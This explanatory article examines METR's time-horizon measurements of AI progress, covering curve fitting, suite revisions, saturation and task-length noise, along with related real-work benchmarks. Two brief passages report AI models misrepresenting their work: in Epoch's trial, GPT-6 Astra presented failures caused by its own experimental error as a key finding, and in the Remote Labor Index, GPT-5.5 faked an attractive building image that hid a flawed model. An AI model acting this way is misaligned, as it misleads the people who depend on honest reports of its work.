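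Some of METR's changes were repairs, such as fixes to scoring code, and these improved the horizon estimates. The other changes are harder to judge, because there is no complete list of software and research work to compare the suites with. Without one, nobody can say whether 131 or 165 days is more accurate for such work in general. METR concluded that it needs to define the distribution of tasks it wants to measure.

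### Where human time says little about difficulty

Even with a fixed suite, a time horizon depends on how the difficulty of tasks for AI rises with the time they take humans. In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of a task's length lowers the log of a model's odds of success by the same amount, whether from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested that assumption on METR's results for 26 AI models.

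Their starting point was a simplified version of METR's curve, in which all the models share one slope. METR had tried this version too, among about a dozen alternatives, and it was the best at predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. It would give Opus 4.6 a horizon of a little over eight hours instead of 12. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in this version with a flexible curve:

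log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log t)

Here p is the chance that a model succeeds on a task that takes humans time t, α is the model's ability, and β is the common slope. The function f converts human time into difficulty for AI. It can be curved but never decreases. If f is a straight line, the formula reduces to the simplified METR curve.

In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) had already said that a more flexible curve of this type would be better, and that it had kept the simple one partly to make its methods easy to understand. The flexible curves METR tried predicted no better than the simple one. Nguyen and Fithian think this is because METR fitted a separate curve to each model. Their f is the same for all 26 models, so every model's results help determine its shape.

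They also built a fuller version, in which each task's difficulty is the value of f for its length, plus an adjustment for the task's family and another for the task itself. This is a form of *item response theory*, the branch of statistics that estimates the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. Exam boards use it to put students who sat different test papers on one scale.

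The fuller version also accounts for similarity between repeated runs of the same task. If runs were independent, as the simpler curve implies, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would contain only passes or only failures. In METR's data, 83% did, so the fuller version gives less weight to repeated runs of one task.

To compare the three versions, Nguyen and Fithian split METR's 79 task families into five groups. They fitted each version to four groups, used it to predict the results in the fifth, and repeated this until they had predictions for all five. They scored the predictions in four ways, including the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the predicted chance and what happened. Another score tests the 50% horizon directly by counting failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones.

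They then computed each score with three weightings of the tasks, for 12 comparisons. Both new versions beat the simplified METR curve on all 12, and the simplified curve had beaten METR's published method on 11.

The 12 comparisons overlap heavily because they use the same predictions on the same tasks, so a gain in all 12 is weaker evidence than it seems. For most individual models, the gain is too small to distinguish from chance. But it is concentrated among models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the reason for it is clear.

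Those horizons lie between 2 and 30 minutes, where f is almost flat. The models' pass rates level off in that range, and a straight line cuts through the plateau. For the strongest models, all three versions give nearly the same curve.

*BRIDGE* (2026) also estimated difficulty from AI results on METR's tasks, and found that a straight line against the logarithm of human time explains 81% of the variation. Despite the apparent contradiction, both findings can hold, because a line can fit the whole range well even if it fits the flat stretch badly. The range from one second to 20 hours is about 16 doublings, and the flat stretch takes up only four of them.

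The local misfit still matters because *BRIDGE* uses its line to estimate human times for tasks that nobody has timed, including those in the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified. If Nguyen and Fithian are right, a task whose difficulty falls in the flat stretch could take a person anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes, and AI results alone could not narrow that range.

### Why equal multiples are unequal gains

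A model's 50% horizon is the human time at which task difficulty matches the model's ability. The more steeply difficulty, f, rises with human time, the more ability a model must gain to extend its horizon by a given amount.

Suppose, hypothetically, that difficulty rises by one unit each time human time doubles, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it rises by only 0.1 units per doubling. Going from a 2-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is a 15-fold increase, or 3.9 doublings, and requires 0.39 units of ability. Going from 30 minutes to seven and a half hours is also a 15-fold increase, but it requires 3.9 units. The two increases look the same size on METR's chart because its vertical axis is logarithmic.

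Nguyen and Fithian's fitted curves show a similar contrast between real models. They calculated each model's chance of success on tasks of seven lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours. The models with 4-minute and 15-minute horizons had similar chances of success at all seven lengths. Elsewhere on the chart, models separated by a similar gap in horizon differed much more.

Errors in estimating a model's ability also change its horizon more in the flat stretch. With the same invented numbers, an error of 0.2 units in estimated ability changes a two-hour horizon by about 15%. In the middle of the flat stretch, the same error changes the horizon by a factor of four, which could put it almost anywhere between 2 and 30 minutes. The flat stretch also magnifies small differences in how analysts fit the data. For some of the six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, Nguyen and Fithian's estimates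 fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

The TH1.1 revision lowered the horizons of the two GPT-4 versions by 57% and 35%, but both are in the flat stretch of the curve, so their performance may have changed only slightly. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% where the curve is steep, so its performance probably differed more between the two suites than that of the GPT-4 versions. The trend since 2023 also starts with the GPT-4-era models, so its speed-up from 165 days to 131 depends partly on the least reliable part of the scale.

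One way to avoid the problem is to plot ability itself. Nguyen and Fithian did this, stretching and shifting their ability scale to match METR's horizons as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities agreed almost perfectly with METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's straight line seems to have captured general ability on these tasks very well, but its conversion of ability into minutes may be wrong for the middle of the range.

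Ability scores would lose the main attraction of time horizons, which is that people know what an hour of work is. Nguyen and Fithian prefer to keep the horizons and publish the conversion curve next to them. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They found the flat stretch on the 228 tasks of TH1.1, and a new mix could move it, remove it or create another. They see no reason to expect the straight line to continue for tasks longer than 30 hours.

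### Running old models on new tasks

Rerunning old models is the best way to find out what a new suite has changed, because the models have stayed the same. Without reruns, a change in the test can look like progress. On TH1.1, GPT-5 had a horizon of 214 minutes, and METR estimated 394 minutes for its successor GPT-5.2, an increase of 84% in four months. If GPT-5 had not been rerun, the only comparison would have been with its 138 minutes on the older suite, TH1, and the horizon would have appeared to nearly triple.

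The reruns have to include weak models as well as strong ones, because TH1.1 moved their estimated horizons in opposite directions and no single correction could work for both. If METR had rerun only o3 and GPT-5, whose horizons rose by 29% and 55%, it might have concluded that TH1.1 lengthens horizons by about 40% and multiplied all the old estimates by 1.4. That would have given the 0314 version of GPT-4 a horizon of 7.6 minutes, but the actual rerun gave 3.5 minutes.

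METR changed its test software at the same time as its tasks, so it tested three models on both the old and new tasks, using both the old and new software. On the old software, the new tasks lowered GPT-4o's time horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6, left Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 56, and raised o3's from 94 to 116. On the new software, they lowered GPT-4o's from 6 to 5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 59 to 57, and raised o3's from 78 to 119. The weakest model's horizon fell and the strongest model's rose on both, which supports METR's view that the tasks matter more than the software. But o3's horizon rose 23% on the old software and 53% on the new, so the size of the task effect is uncertain even for o3.

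Reruns alone cannot show whether the added tasks come from a different population or are an unlucky draw from the same one. Analysts also need to compare the added tasks with old tasks of the same length. If both sets came from one population, some added tasks would be harder than the old ones and some easier, but by no more than the usual variation between task families. If the added short tasks were consistently harder and the added long ones consistently easier, that would mean the population had changed. Running more models measures the difficulty of the 73 added tasks more precisely, but it does not increase the number of tasks in the sample. METR has published its data for both suites, so anyone can make this comparison.

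METR did not rerun 19 models. It says some were no longer available, some would have needed major changes to their scaffolds, and some had been too far behind the leaders at release to affect the trend. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed the scaffold changes. Their old horizons are probably still about right, because those estimates depend mainly on tasks that take seconds, and the number of such tasks did not change. If a model's maker has withdrawn it, nobody will be able to check whether its old estimate still holds, and each later suite will make that estimate harder to interpret.

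METR avoided this for o1-preview and the 0314 version of GPT-4 by testing them on the new tasks before OpenAI retired the models. It ran both on the old software, so the software change cannot explain GPT-4's 35% fall.

Models with public weights are more durable reference points because anyone with a copy can keep running them. Several already have TH1 horizons, from two minutes for Qwen2-72B to 58 minutes for Kimi K2 Thinking. METR had little reason to rerun them to measure a trend in the best models, but their horizons would cover much of the range where TH1 and TH1.1 disagree most.

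Testers can also link old and new results by giving new models the old tasks. METR did this with Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 270 minutes on the TH1 tasks with the new software. This lets testers keep measuring the old quantity after a revision, but it works less well once models pass nearly all the old tasks.

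## When models outgrow the test

A test reaches *saturation* when models do so well on it that their scores no longer distinguish the strong ones. MMLU, a 2020 benchmark of multiple-choice questions on subjects from history to genetics, saturated in about four years. Lee reports that GPT-3 scored 43.9% on it, GPT-4 86.4% and GPT-4.1 90.2%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93%. The leading models since 2024 have all scored between 88% and 93%, and differences that small could be noise.

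A time horizon has no maximum, so models' scores can't cluster there. As a model starts to pass the hardest tasks in METR's suite, its estimated horizon keeps rising, and the interval around the estimate widens upwards until it has practically no upper limit.

### How the upper bound disappears

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are ten 16-hour tasks, and METR's curve has a slope of 1. Based on those ten tasks alone, a model that passes five has an estimated horizon of 16 hours. If it passes eight, its odds of success are four to one, so the estimate is 64 hours. With nine passes, it is 144 hours. If the model passes all ten, a longer horizon always fits the results better than a shorter one, so there is no best estimate.

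The tester also has to estimate the slope. Nine passes out of ten imply a horizon of 48 hours if the slope is 2, but 1,296 hours if it is 0.5. Results on tasks well beyond the horizon would show how quickly success falls, but this suite has no such tasks.

METR's bootstrap produces a wide interval when a model fails few of the longest tasks. Each round leaves out some of the roughly 80 task families. If all of a model's failures on the longest tasks come from two families, about 13% of rounds contain neither. In those rounds, failures on shorter tasks still lower the fitted curve, but the estimated horizon can be many times longer. A 95% interval excludes only the top 2.5% of rounds, so these longer horizons determine its upper end unless the failures come from at least four families.

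The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 has an interval of 5 to 66 hours, a factor of 2.4 below the estimate and 5.5 above it. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. The 14.5-hour figure seems to predate the March correction.

METR had already run into this problem with Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that METR attributed the model's upper limit of more than 20 hours to limited data. The longer tasks in TH1.1 lowered that limit at the end of January 2026. METR added Opus 4.6 to its page on 20 February, and the new model's upper limit was more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

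On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and noted that it considers TH1.1 measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* put the model at about 16 hours, the upper edge of the reliable range.

No task in TH1.1 takes more than 30 hours, which is less than twice a 16-hour horizon. With a slope of 0.6, roughly that of Opus 4.6, models with horizons of 16, 32 and 64 hours would pass 41%, 51% and 61% of 30-hour tasks. If the suite had ten such tasks, the 32-hour and 64-hour models would differ by one pass on average.

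### A better record and a shorter horizon

Near the edge of the suite, even very easy tasks can affect the estimate, which is why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when a METR analyst turned its failures on tasks under 15 minutes into passes. The slopes and success rates in this table follow from the horizons that METR gives for the real and altered results:

| | Real results | All short tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
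| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 9 hours |
| 80% horizon | about 1 hour 10 minutes | just over 2 hours |
| Slope | about 0.6 | about 0.95 |
| Predicted success on one-minute tasks | 98% | 99.7% |
| Predicted success on 30-hour tasks | 37% | 24% |

METR's fitting method heavily penalizes any curve under which an observed result is nearly impossible. On the steeper curve, the chance of failing a one-minute task is roughly 1 in 400, but Opus 4.6 occasionally fails such tasks. A flatter curve raises that chance to about 1 in 50, which reduces the penalty for these failures by more than it increases the penalty elsewhere.

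The two curves cross at a task length of five to six hours, where both predict about 60% success. The flatter curve predicts less success on shorter tasks and more on longer ones, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. Failures on trivial tasks therefore lengthen the estimated horizon. Results on very long tasks could correct this, but the suite has no such tasks.

The same change hardly affected the 50% horizons of other models, because those horizons fall further inside the suite's range of task lengths, where results on both shorter and longer tasks constrain the fitted curve. For a model near the top of that range, the horizon can rise or fall by a few hours without the model getting better or worse at long tasks.

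METR's statistical mistake also worked through the slope. The fit should have maximised L, the weighted log-likelihood of the results. Until 3 March 2026 it maximised

C × L − (sum of β²), with C = 10

where β is a model's slope. Subtracting β² favours flat curves. In strong models, whose halfway points lie to the right of most tasks, flattening the curve moves that point further right. In weak models it tends to move the point further left. The mistake therefore exaggerated the distance between weak and strong models as well as the horizons of the strong ones. METR corrected it by raising C to 100,000, which makes the penalty negligible.

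The resulting cut of up to 20% in recent models' 50% horizons equals at most about six weeks of progress at TH1.1's pace since 2023, which is small compared with the confidence intervals. But the same penalty had less effect on the 50% horizons of earlier models when METR used it on them, and the error grew as models approached the end of the suite.

### Other reasonable curves

The analyst then tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data, most chosen to limit the influence of odd failures. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so even the easiest task has a 1-in-200 chance of failure. Research on human reliability suggests that people fail trivial tasks about that often.

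Another analysis replaces METR's S-shaped curve with one based on the Cauchy distribution, which approaches 100% success much more slowly. Ten units from the point of 50% success, the failure rate is one in 31 under the Cauchy function, compared with one in 22,000 under METR's.

A third option keeps METR's curve but fits it by minimising the squared gap between predicted and observed success rates. This limits the penalty for any single failure to four times the penalty for failing a task with a predicted 50% chance of success, whereas the penalty under METR's rule has no limit.

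The analyst also tried methods that assume almost nothing about the curve's shape, such as averaging success rates over all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. Across all the methods tried, reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The version with one slope for all models best predicted results on left-out task families, which suggests that giving each model its own slope mostly adds noise. Several of the others, including METR's own curve, did about equally well, so the data do not clearly show which of them is best.

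Most of the alternatives shorten Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, while its confidence interval extends mainly upwards. These results are compatible because the bootstrap varies the tasks but keeps the shape of the curve fixed. The interval reaches 66 hours because of a lack of failures on long tasks, and this analysis gives no reason to think the model is anywhere near that good. The best estimate is more likely to be too high than too low.

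### What uncertain task lengths add

Noise in the human times also inflates horizon estimates, because a model that passes tasks with overestimated lengths gets credit for too many hours. In the check described earlier, some models still had horizons above eight hours after all task lengths were capped at eight hours. METR takes this as a sign that a few extreme overestimates do not explain the long horizons.

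In METR's other check, SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), the analyst added noise to the task lengths, refitted the curve 200 times at each level of added noise, and extrapolated back to zero noise. If adding as much noise as the lengths already contain makes the horizon 50% longer, removing the existing noise should make it about a third shorter.

For Opus 4.6, the method gave these 50% horizons. The unadjusted figures follow from the percentage changes that METR reports.

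| Curve | Unadjusted, all tasks | Noise-adjusted, all tasks | Noise-adjusted, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's curve | 11 h 59 min | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| METR's curve with a 99.5% ceiling | about 11 h 10 min | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |
| Weibull (borrowed from survival analysis) | about 11 h 10 min | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |

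Before the adjustment, the four estimates for all tasks range from about 8 to 12 hours. Afterwards, they are within about an hour of each other. They could still share the same error, because all four depend on the same assumptions about the noise and on extrapolating to a noise level that nobody has observed. In the simulations for METR's curve, adding as much noise as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes lengthened the horizon by 150%.

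The private-task column excludes the five optimisation tasks that Opus 4.6 did well on. Leaving those out and applying the noise adjustment gives an estimated horizon of a little over five hours, near the bottom of METR's interval.

Noise had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5, so the adjustment, if it is right, mainly reduces the estimate of recent progress. A 36% cut to the newest model's horizon is about two-thirds of a doubling, or 12 weeks of progress at TH1.1's pace since 2023.

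### Whether a higher pass mark leaves room

After METR published the Mythos estimate, the forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that the model had broken METR's graph. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called this a red herring. He argued that the suite looks exhausted only at a 50% success rate, and that there is "plenty of headroom left" at 80% and more at 95%. He also thinks 50% is too low a bar for software people have to rely on.

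TH1.1 can still measure progress at the 80% success level. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, and the suite has many tasks both shorter and longer than that. It can still detect an increase in the 80% horizon from one hour to three, even if it can't distinguish a 50% horizon of 30 hours from one of 60.

The amount of room is uncertain, however, because the 80% horizon comes from the same fitted curve. In METR's formula it equals the 50% horizon times (1/4)^(1/β), where β is the slope, so it depends heavily on the slope. Switching between reasonable curves changes Opus 4.6's 80% horizon by a factor of two and its 50% horizon by a factor of 1.5. Noise in task lengths probably also biases the 80% horizon downwards, because models fail unexpectedly on long tasks mislabelled as short.

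The slope can also hide progress. The Decoder reported that Opus 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, about the same as older models, although its 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was a record, and concluded that the model excelled mainly on longer tasks. That contrast may be partly real, but METR was still penalising steep slopes at the time, which lowered 80% horizons for all models.

If the 80% horizon also becomes unreliable at 16 hours and grows at the pace the 50% horizon showed on TH1.1, Opus 4.6's published figure leaves about 16 months before it reaches that limit, or 12 months if the true figure is twice as high. Either period would be useful, but the test would still become unreliable fairly soon.

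Horizon estimates at 95% or 99% reliability depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve. With the slope of about 0.6 from Opus 4.6's real results, the formula gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, while the steeper curve from the altered results gives more than four minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more very short tasks and be more sensitive to broken ones. If 1% of the tasks were impossible to pass, even a perfect model could hardly show 99% reliability.

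Marcus raises a second question, how reliable models are on work that takes an hour or two, and the old tasks can partly answer it. But the graph's main line shows 50% horizons, and Wildeford's concern was justified for those.

### Tasks of up to 200 hours

Extending the main line of horizon estimates required longer tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took contractors eight hours or less. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so by Lee's calculation one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to quit their jobs to attempt a task that long.

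TH2, which Kinniment and colleagues presented on 20 November 2026, extends the range of task lengths to 200 hours, or five 40-hour weeks. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones. Few TH2 tasks have formal human baselines, so their lengths are mainly estimates.

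On these tasks, Kinniment and colleagues estimate a doubling time of 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, with a range from about fivefold to more than fiftyfold. TH1.1's doubling times were 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for models since 2024. The new result supports rapid growth but doesn't show that the pace has changed, since both earlier figures fall inside the new interval.

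As with TH1.1, errors in the estimated lengths would bias this trend if they grew with task length. Suppose estimators exaggerate 100-hour tasks by twice as much as 10-hour tasks, and 10-hour tasks by twice as much as one-hour tasks. Every tenfold rise in true length would then look like a twentyfold rise, and a measured doubling time of 3.6 months would correspond to a true one of 4.7 months. If estimators instead underestimate long projects, as people often do, progress is faster than it looks. A few full-length human attempts would help more than many extra estimates, because they could reveal an error that all the estimators share.

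The added range may not last long either. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon grows from 16 to 200 hours in about 13 months. The interval gives a range of eight to 18 months.

Kinniment and colleagues also present MCI, METR's own capability index. An index can in principle rank models on tasks that nobody has timed, although a gain in points means less to most people than a gain in hours.

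OpenAI's records of its own research work show that its agents are still far from saturating real jobs. Between March and October 2026, the agents' estimated success rate without help rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, using the middle of each range, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, a doubling time of about five months.

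The calculation is rough because it fits a curve to two points, the minimum needed, and the March horizon lies outside the range of the data. OpenAI also estimated both the success rates and the task lengths. Still, a two-hour horizon in October is far below the 16 hours METR estimated for Mythos in May, and differences between the models are unlikely to explain the gap. Models can master the hardest tasks in a suite while still failing at much of the work outside it.

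### Looking at how models pass

Evaluators may also be able to learn more from the tasks they already have. A pass-or-fail score records only whether the model succeeded, while the transcript of an attempt records its reasoning, messages and tool use. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a paper from the research programme LASR Labs and several other institutions, tests whether transcripts of correct answers can reveal how capable a model is.

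The researchers recreated saturation with old data. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used seven or eight models from one half-year as a reference group for eight from the next. They counted an item as saturated if the three best reference models all answered it correctly. They used item response theory on the other, harder items to measure each new model's true ability.

They then tried to predict that ability using only the new model's transcripts on saturated items it had answered correctly, so accuracy could not inform the prediction. The items came from benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity, and the main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026.

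The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which an AI judge compares two transcripts for signs of capability. The researchers used the reference models, whose abilities they knew, to turn these comparisons into predictions. Other methods scored each transcript separately, converted its text into numbers representing its meaning, or measured simple features such as length. As a baseline, the researchers assumed that every new model had the average ability of the reference models.

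| Method | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1.37 |
| Separate scores | 1.01 |
| Text converted to numbers | 1.01 |
| Simple features | 0.86 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging cut the squared error to about a fifth of the baseline's. On the ability scale, the typical error fell from about 1.2 to 0.5. None of the other methods was reliably better than the baseline overall. The gain from pairwise judging was largest in coding, where the error fell from 2.14 to 0.14, and was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

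The baseline is easy to beat, though, because it assumes no progress, and new models are usually better than those of the previous half-year. A forecaster who added the usual six months of improvement would probably have beaten it without reading any transcripts. A fair test of the method is how much it adds to such a forecast, and especially whether it can identify a model well ahead of the trend.

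Encouragingly, pairwise judging's errors did not grow as new models moved further beyond the best reference model, while the other methods' errors did. Pairwise judging also beat the baseline on all six closed models tested on coding, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even with their reasoning hidden.

Hidden reasoning makes the task harder. For the main test models, removing the reasoning from transcripts increased the error from 0.18 to 0.62 in coding and from 0.20 to 0.75 in cybersecurity. Removing the tool use increased the error by a similar amount in cybersecurity but made no difference in coding. The models' ordinary messages contributed little anywhere. Companies often withhold the reasoning of their best models, so outside evaluators may have to work without one of the most useful parts of the transcript.

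The method failed worst in early 2025, with the first models in the test that reasoned at length before answering. The judges had only non-reasoning models for reference, and they underestimated the new models' mathematical ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the three others from the same period. Deleting the reasoning text only roughly halved the larger error, so the longer transcripts can't explain all of it.

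This failure is bad for safety work because evaluators most need a warning about a model that breaks the trend. They can already make a fair guess about one that continues it. Transcripts could help them rank similar models while they build harder tasks, but a low estimate for a new kind of model would not be good evidence that the model is weak.

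## Adding new kinds of work

Longer programming tasks measure how far a model has progressed at programming. They provide little evidence about whether it can choose a good research question or draw a readable chart, and adding many more of them would not change that. When METR doubled its number of tasks of eight hours or more in January 2026, it mostly got a more precise estimate of much the same quantity. Adding a new kind of work changes the quantity being estimated, and it can also reveal that an old test measured something other than what its name suggests.

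BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, may be such a test. A typical question describes two people, one old and one young, and asks which is forgetful. In half of the questions the passage contains the answer, and in the rest the right answer is that nobody can tell. Whatever prejudices a model has picked up, its score will depend mainly on how carefully it reads. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning tests than like other bias tests.

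This is a problem of construct validity, and it matters in practice because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for new commercial models. A company that wants to know about bias needs another kind of test, such as one that measures how a model describes people in open-ended writing.

METR's software tasks have a milder version of the problem. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin quotes METR's list of ways the tasks differ from real work. A program can score all of them, none involves other agents, and few limit resources or penalize a single mistake. Lee points out that workplace tasks depend on other tasks, their goals change, and people may disagree about whether someone did the job well.

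Witkin concludes that METR's benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. That would follow if progress on software were no guide to progress on other kinds of work, and testers can check whether it is.

### Time horizons in other fields

Kwa and Cheng made the first broad check for METR in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). They estimated time horizons from existing benchmarks in several fields, using a method that could work with coarser data than METR's own. They warned that any single result was noisy.

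On science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming, the best models had 50% horizons of roughly one to three hours or more, which doubled every two to six months. METR's software figures were therefore not peculiar to its own tasks. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace. At a doubling time of four months, a gap of that size equals about two years of progress. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

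In video understanding, the time a task took people was only weakly related to whether AI models succeeded. Models answered more than half of the questions about hour-long videos. This makes sense because a question about an hour-long video may depend on only ten seconds of it. A person has to watch the whole hour, but the question is no harder than the same one about a short clip.

When success hardly depends on length, the horizon becomes almost meaningless. Suppose a model's slope is 0.1 and its success rate on one-hour videos rises from 55% to 60%. Under METR's formula, the model's 50% horizon becomes nearly eight times longer. With a slope of 1, the same improvement would lengthen it by 23%.

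Office work may be similar in some ways. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026) tested models on more than 3,000 text-based tasks derived from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. People who do those jobs gave over 17,000 ratings. On tasks that take a person three to four hours, models succeeded about 50% of the time in mid-2024 and about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Success rates rose across a wide range of tasks, with little sign of the sudden surges that METR's steep curves would imply.

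By that measure, the models of mid-2024 had a 50% horizon of three to four hours. GPT-4o, from the same period, had a horizon of under ten minutes on METR's tasks, so software tasks do not always make models look more capable. Part of the difference comes from the standard for success, since Mertens and colleagues accepted work of minimally sufficient quality, while METR's longer tasks usually require a program to run correctly. Tasks that take a human an hour differ in difficulty for models from field to field, and nobody has found a conversion rate that holds for all fields.

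### Tasks that need judgement

Most of the fields Kwa and Cheng covered still consisted of tasks with answers a computer could check, and AI companies train models heavily on such tasks. Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up in AI progress appears mainly in programming and mathematics, and it cautions that progress may not have sped up in work whose results are harder to verify.

Kinniment and colleagues included some of that work in METR's November 2026 update. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new AI evaluations, and METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

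METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This rating is consistent with none of the designs being useful if METR sets the bar somewhat below what it would use. Two ratings a year apart cannot yield a doubling time, because the difference between them is not measured in any unit. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

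METR (2026) had already included rated arguments among the five tasks it gave Opus 5.5 in September, before the model's release. The arguments came from a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, which the November result probably used too.

If such a test measures agreement with human raters, scoring below people is more significant than it sounds. Suppose each person's rating is a shared view plus independent noise, and any two people's ratings correlate at 0.6. A model that predicted the shared view perfectly would correlate with each person's ratings at √0.6, or about 0.77, and so would beat every human rater. Models had not reached even the human level, which is well below the best possible score on this kind of task.

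### Doing the staff's own work

Epoch AI, which publishes the ECI, built a test from its employees' jobs. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would. Epoch scored the results against a rubric of the requirements it sets for human work. Only a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task to a model.

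The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted them. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at work that involves judgement or picking up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many samples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, unlike the simple one a designer made. More worryingly, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget (the amount of text a model may produce), so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

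*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on a new set of six models. None met the employee standard, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the highest ECI scores.

A score of 65% does not mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job, as Hong and colleagues stress, because the remaining requirements may be the hard ones. Even if every requirement were equally hard, a model that had a 65% chance of meeting each of a task's ten requirements, independently of the others, would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. It would need about a 93% chance on each requirement to complete half of such tasks. Real requirements are not independent, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show how a model could improve steadily for a long time and then start finishing whole tasks quite suddenly.

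Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 now produces an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and staff partly automate that step. Removing it makes sense for a test of what AI cannot yet do, but it also lowers the average score. If the chart task had been kept as a twelfth task, with full marks and equal weight, a score of 65% would have been 68%. A tester who keeps removing the tasks that models master could report much the same score every year while models take over more of the job.

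Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a small sample of the world's work. The Remote Labor Index is broader, with 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and product design. Human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in under eight months. Claude Fable 5 got the top score, but the testers could try it on only 218 projects before the US government restricted access to it. If it had failed the other 22, it would still have scored 14.6%.

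The level is low but rising fast, and either fact alone would mislead a reader. The project also shows why this kind of coverage is expensive. When the testers replaced human judges with AI judges, the AI judges gave GPT-5.5 almost three times its proper score. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the flawed 3D model underneath.

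### Success rates inside OpenAI

Company records offer much larger samples of real work, at least from one kind of workplace. In OpenAI's records, the agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour research tasks rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, but the rates vary widely by type of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure from August to October.

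Researchers chose these tasks rather than sampling them at random, and what they chose to delegate changed as the agents improved. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from this change.

In principle, changes in which tasks researchers delegate could account for all of the published improvement. Suppose that agents complete 50% of easy two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of hard ones, and that these rates never change. If a third of the delegated tasks are easy, the overall success rate is 23%. If nine-tenths are easy, it is 46%. Researchers could have produced the published improvement with the same model by learning what their agents were good at and delegating more of those tasks.

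The choice of tasks can also hide progress. Suppose the rates rise to 80% on easy tasks and 30% on hard ones. If a third of the tasks were easy, the overall rate would double from 23% to 47%. But if researchers now trusted their agents with more of the hard tasks, so that only a fifth of the tasks were easy, the overall rate would reach 40%.

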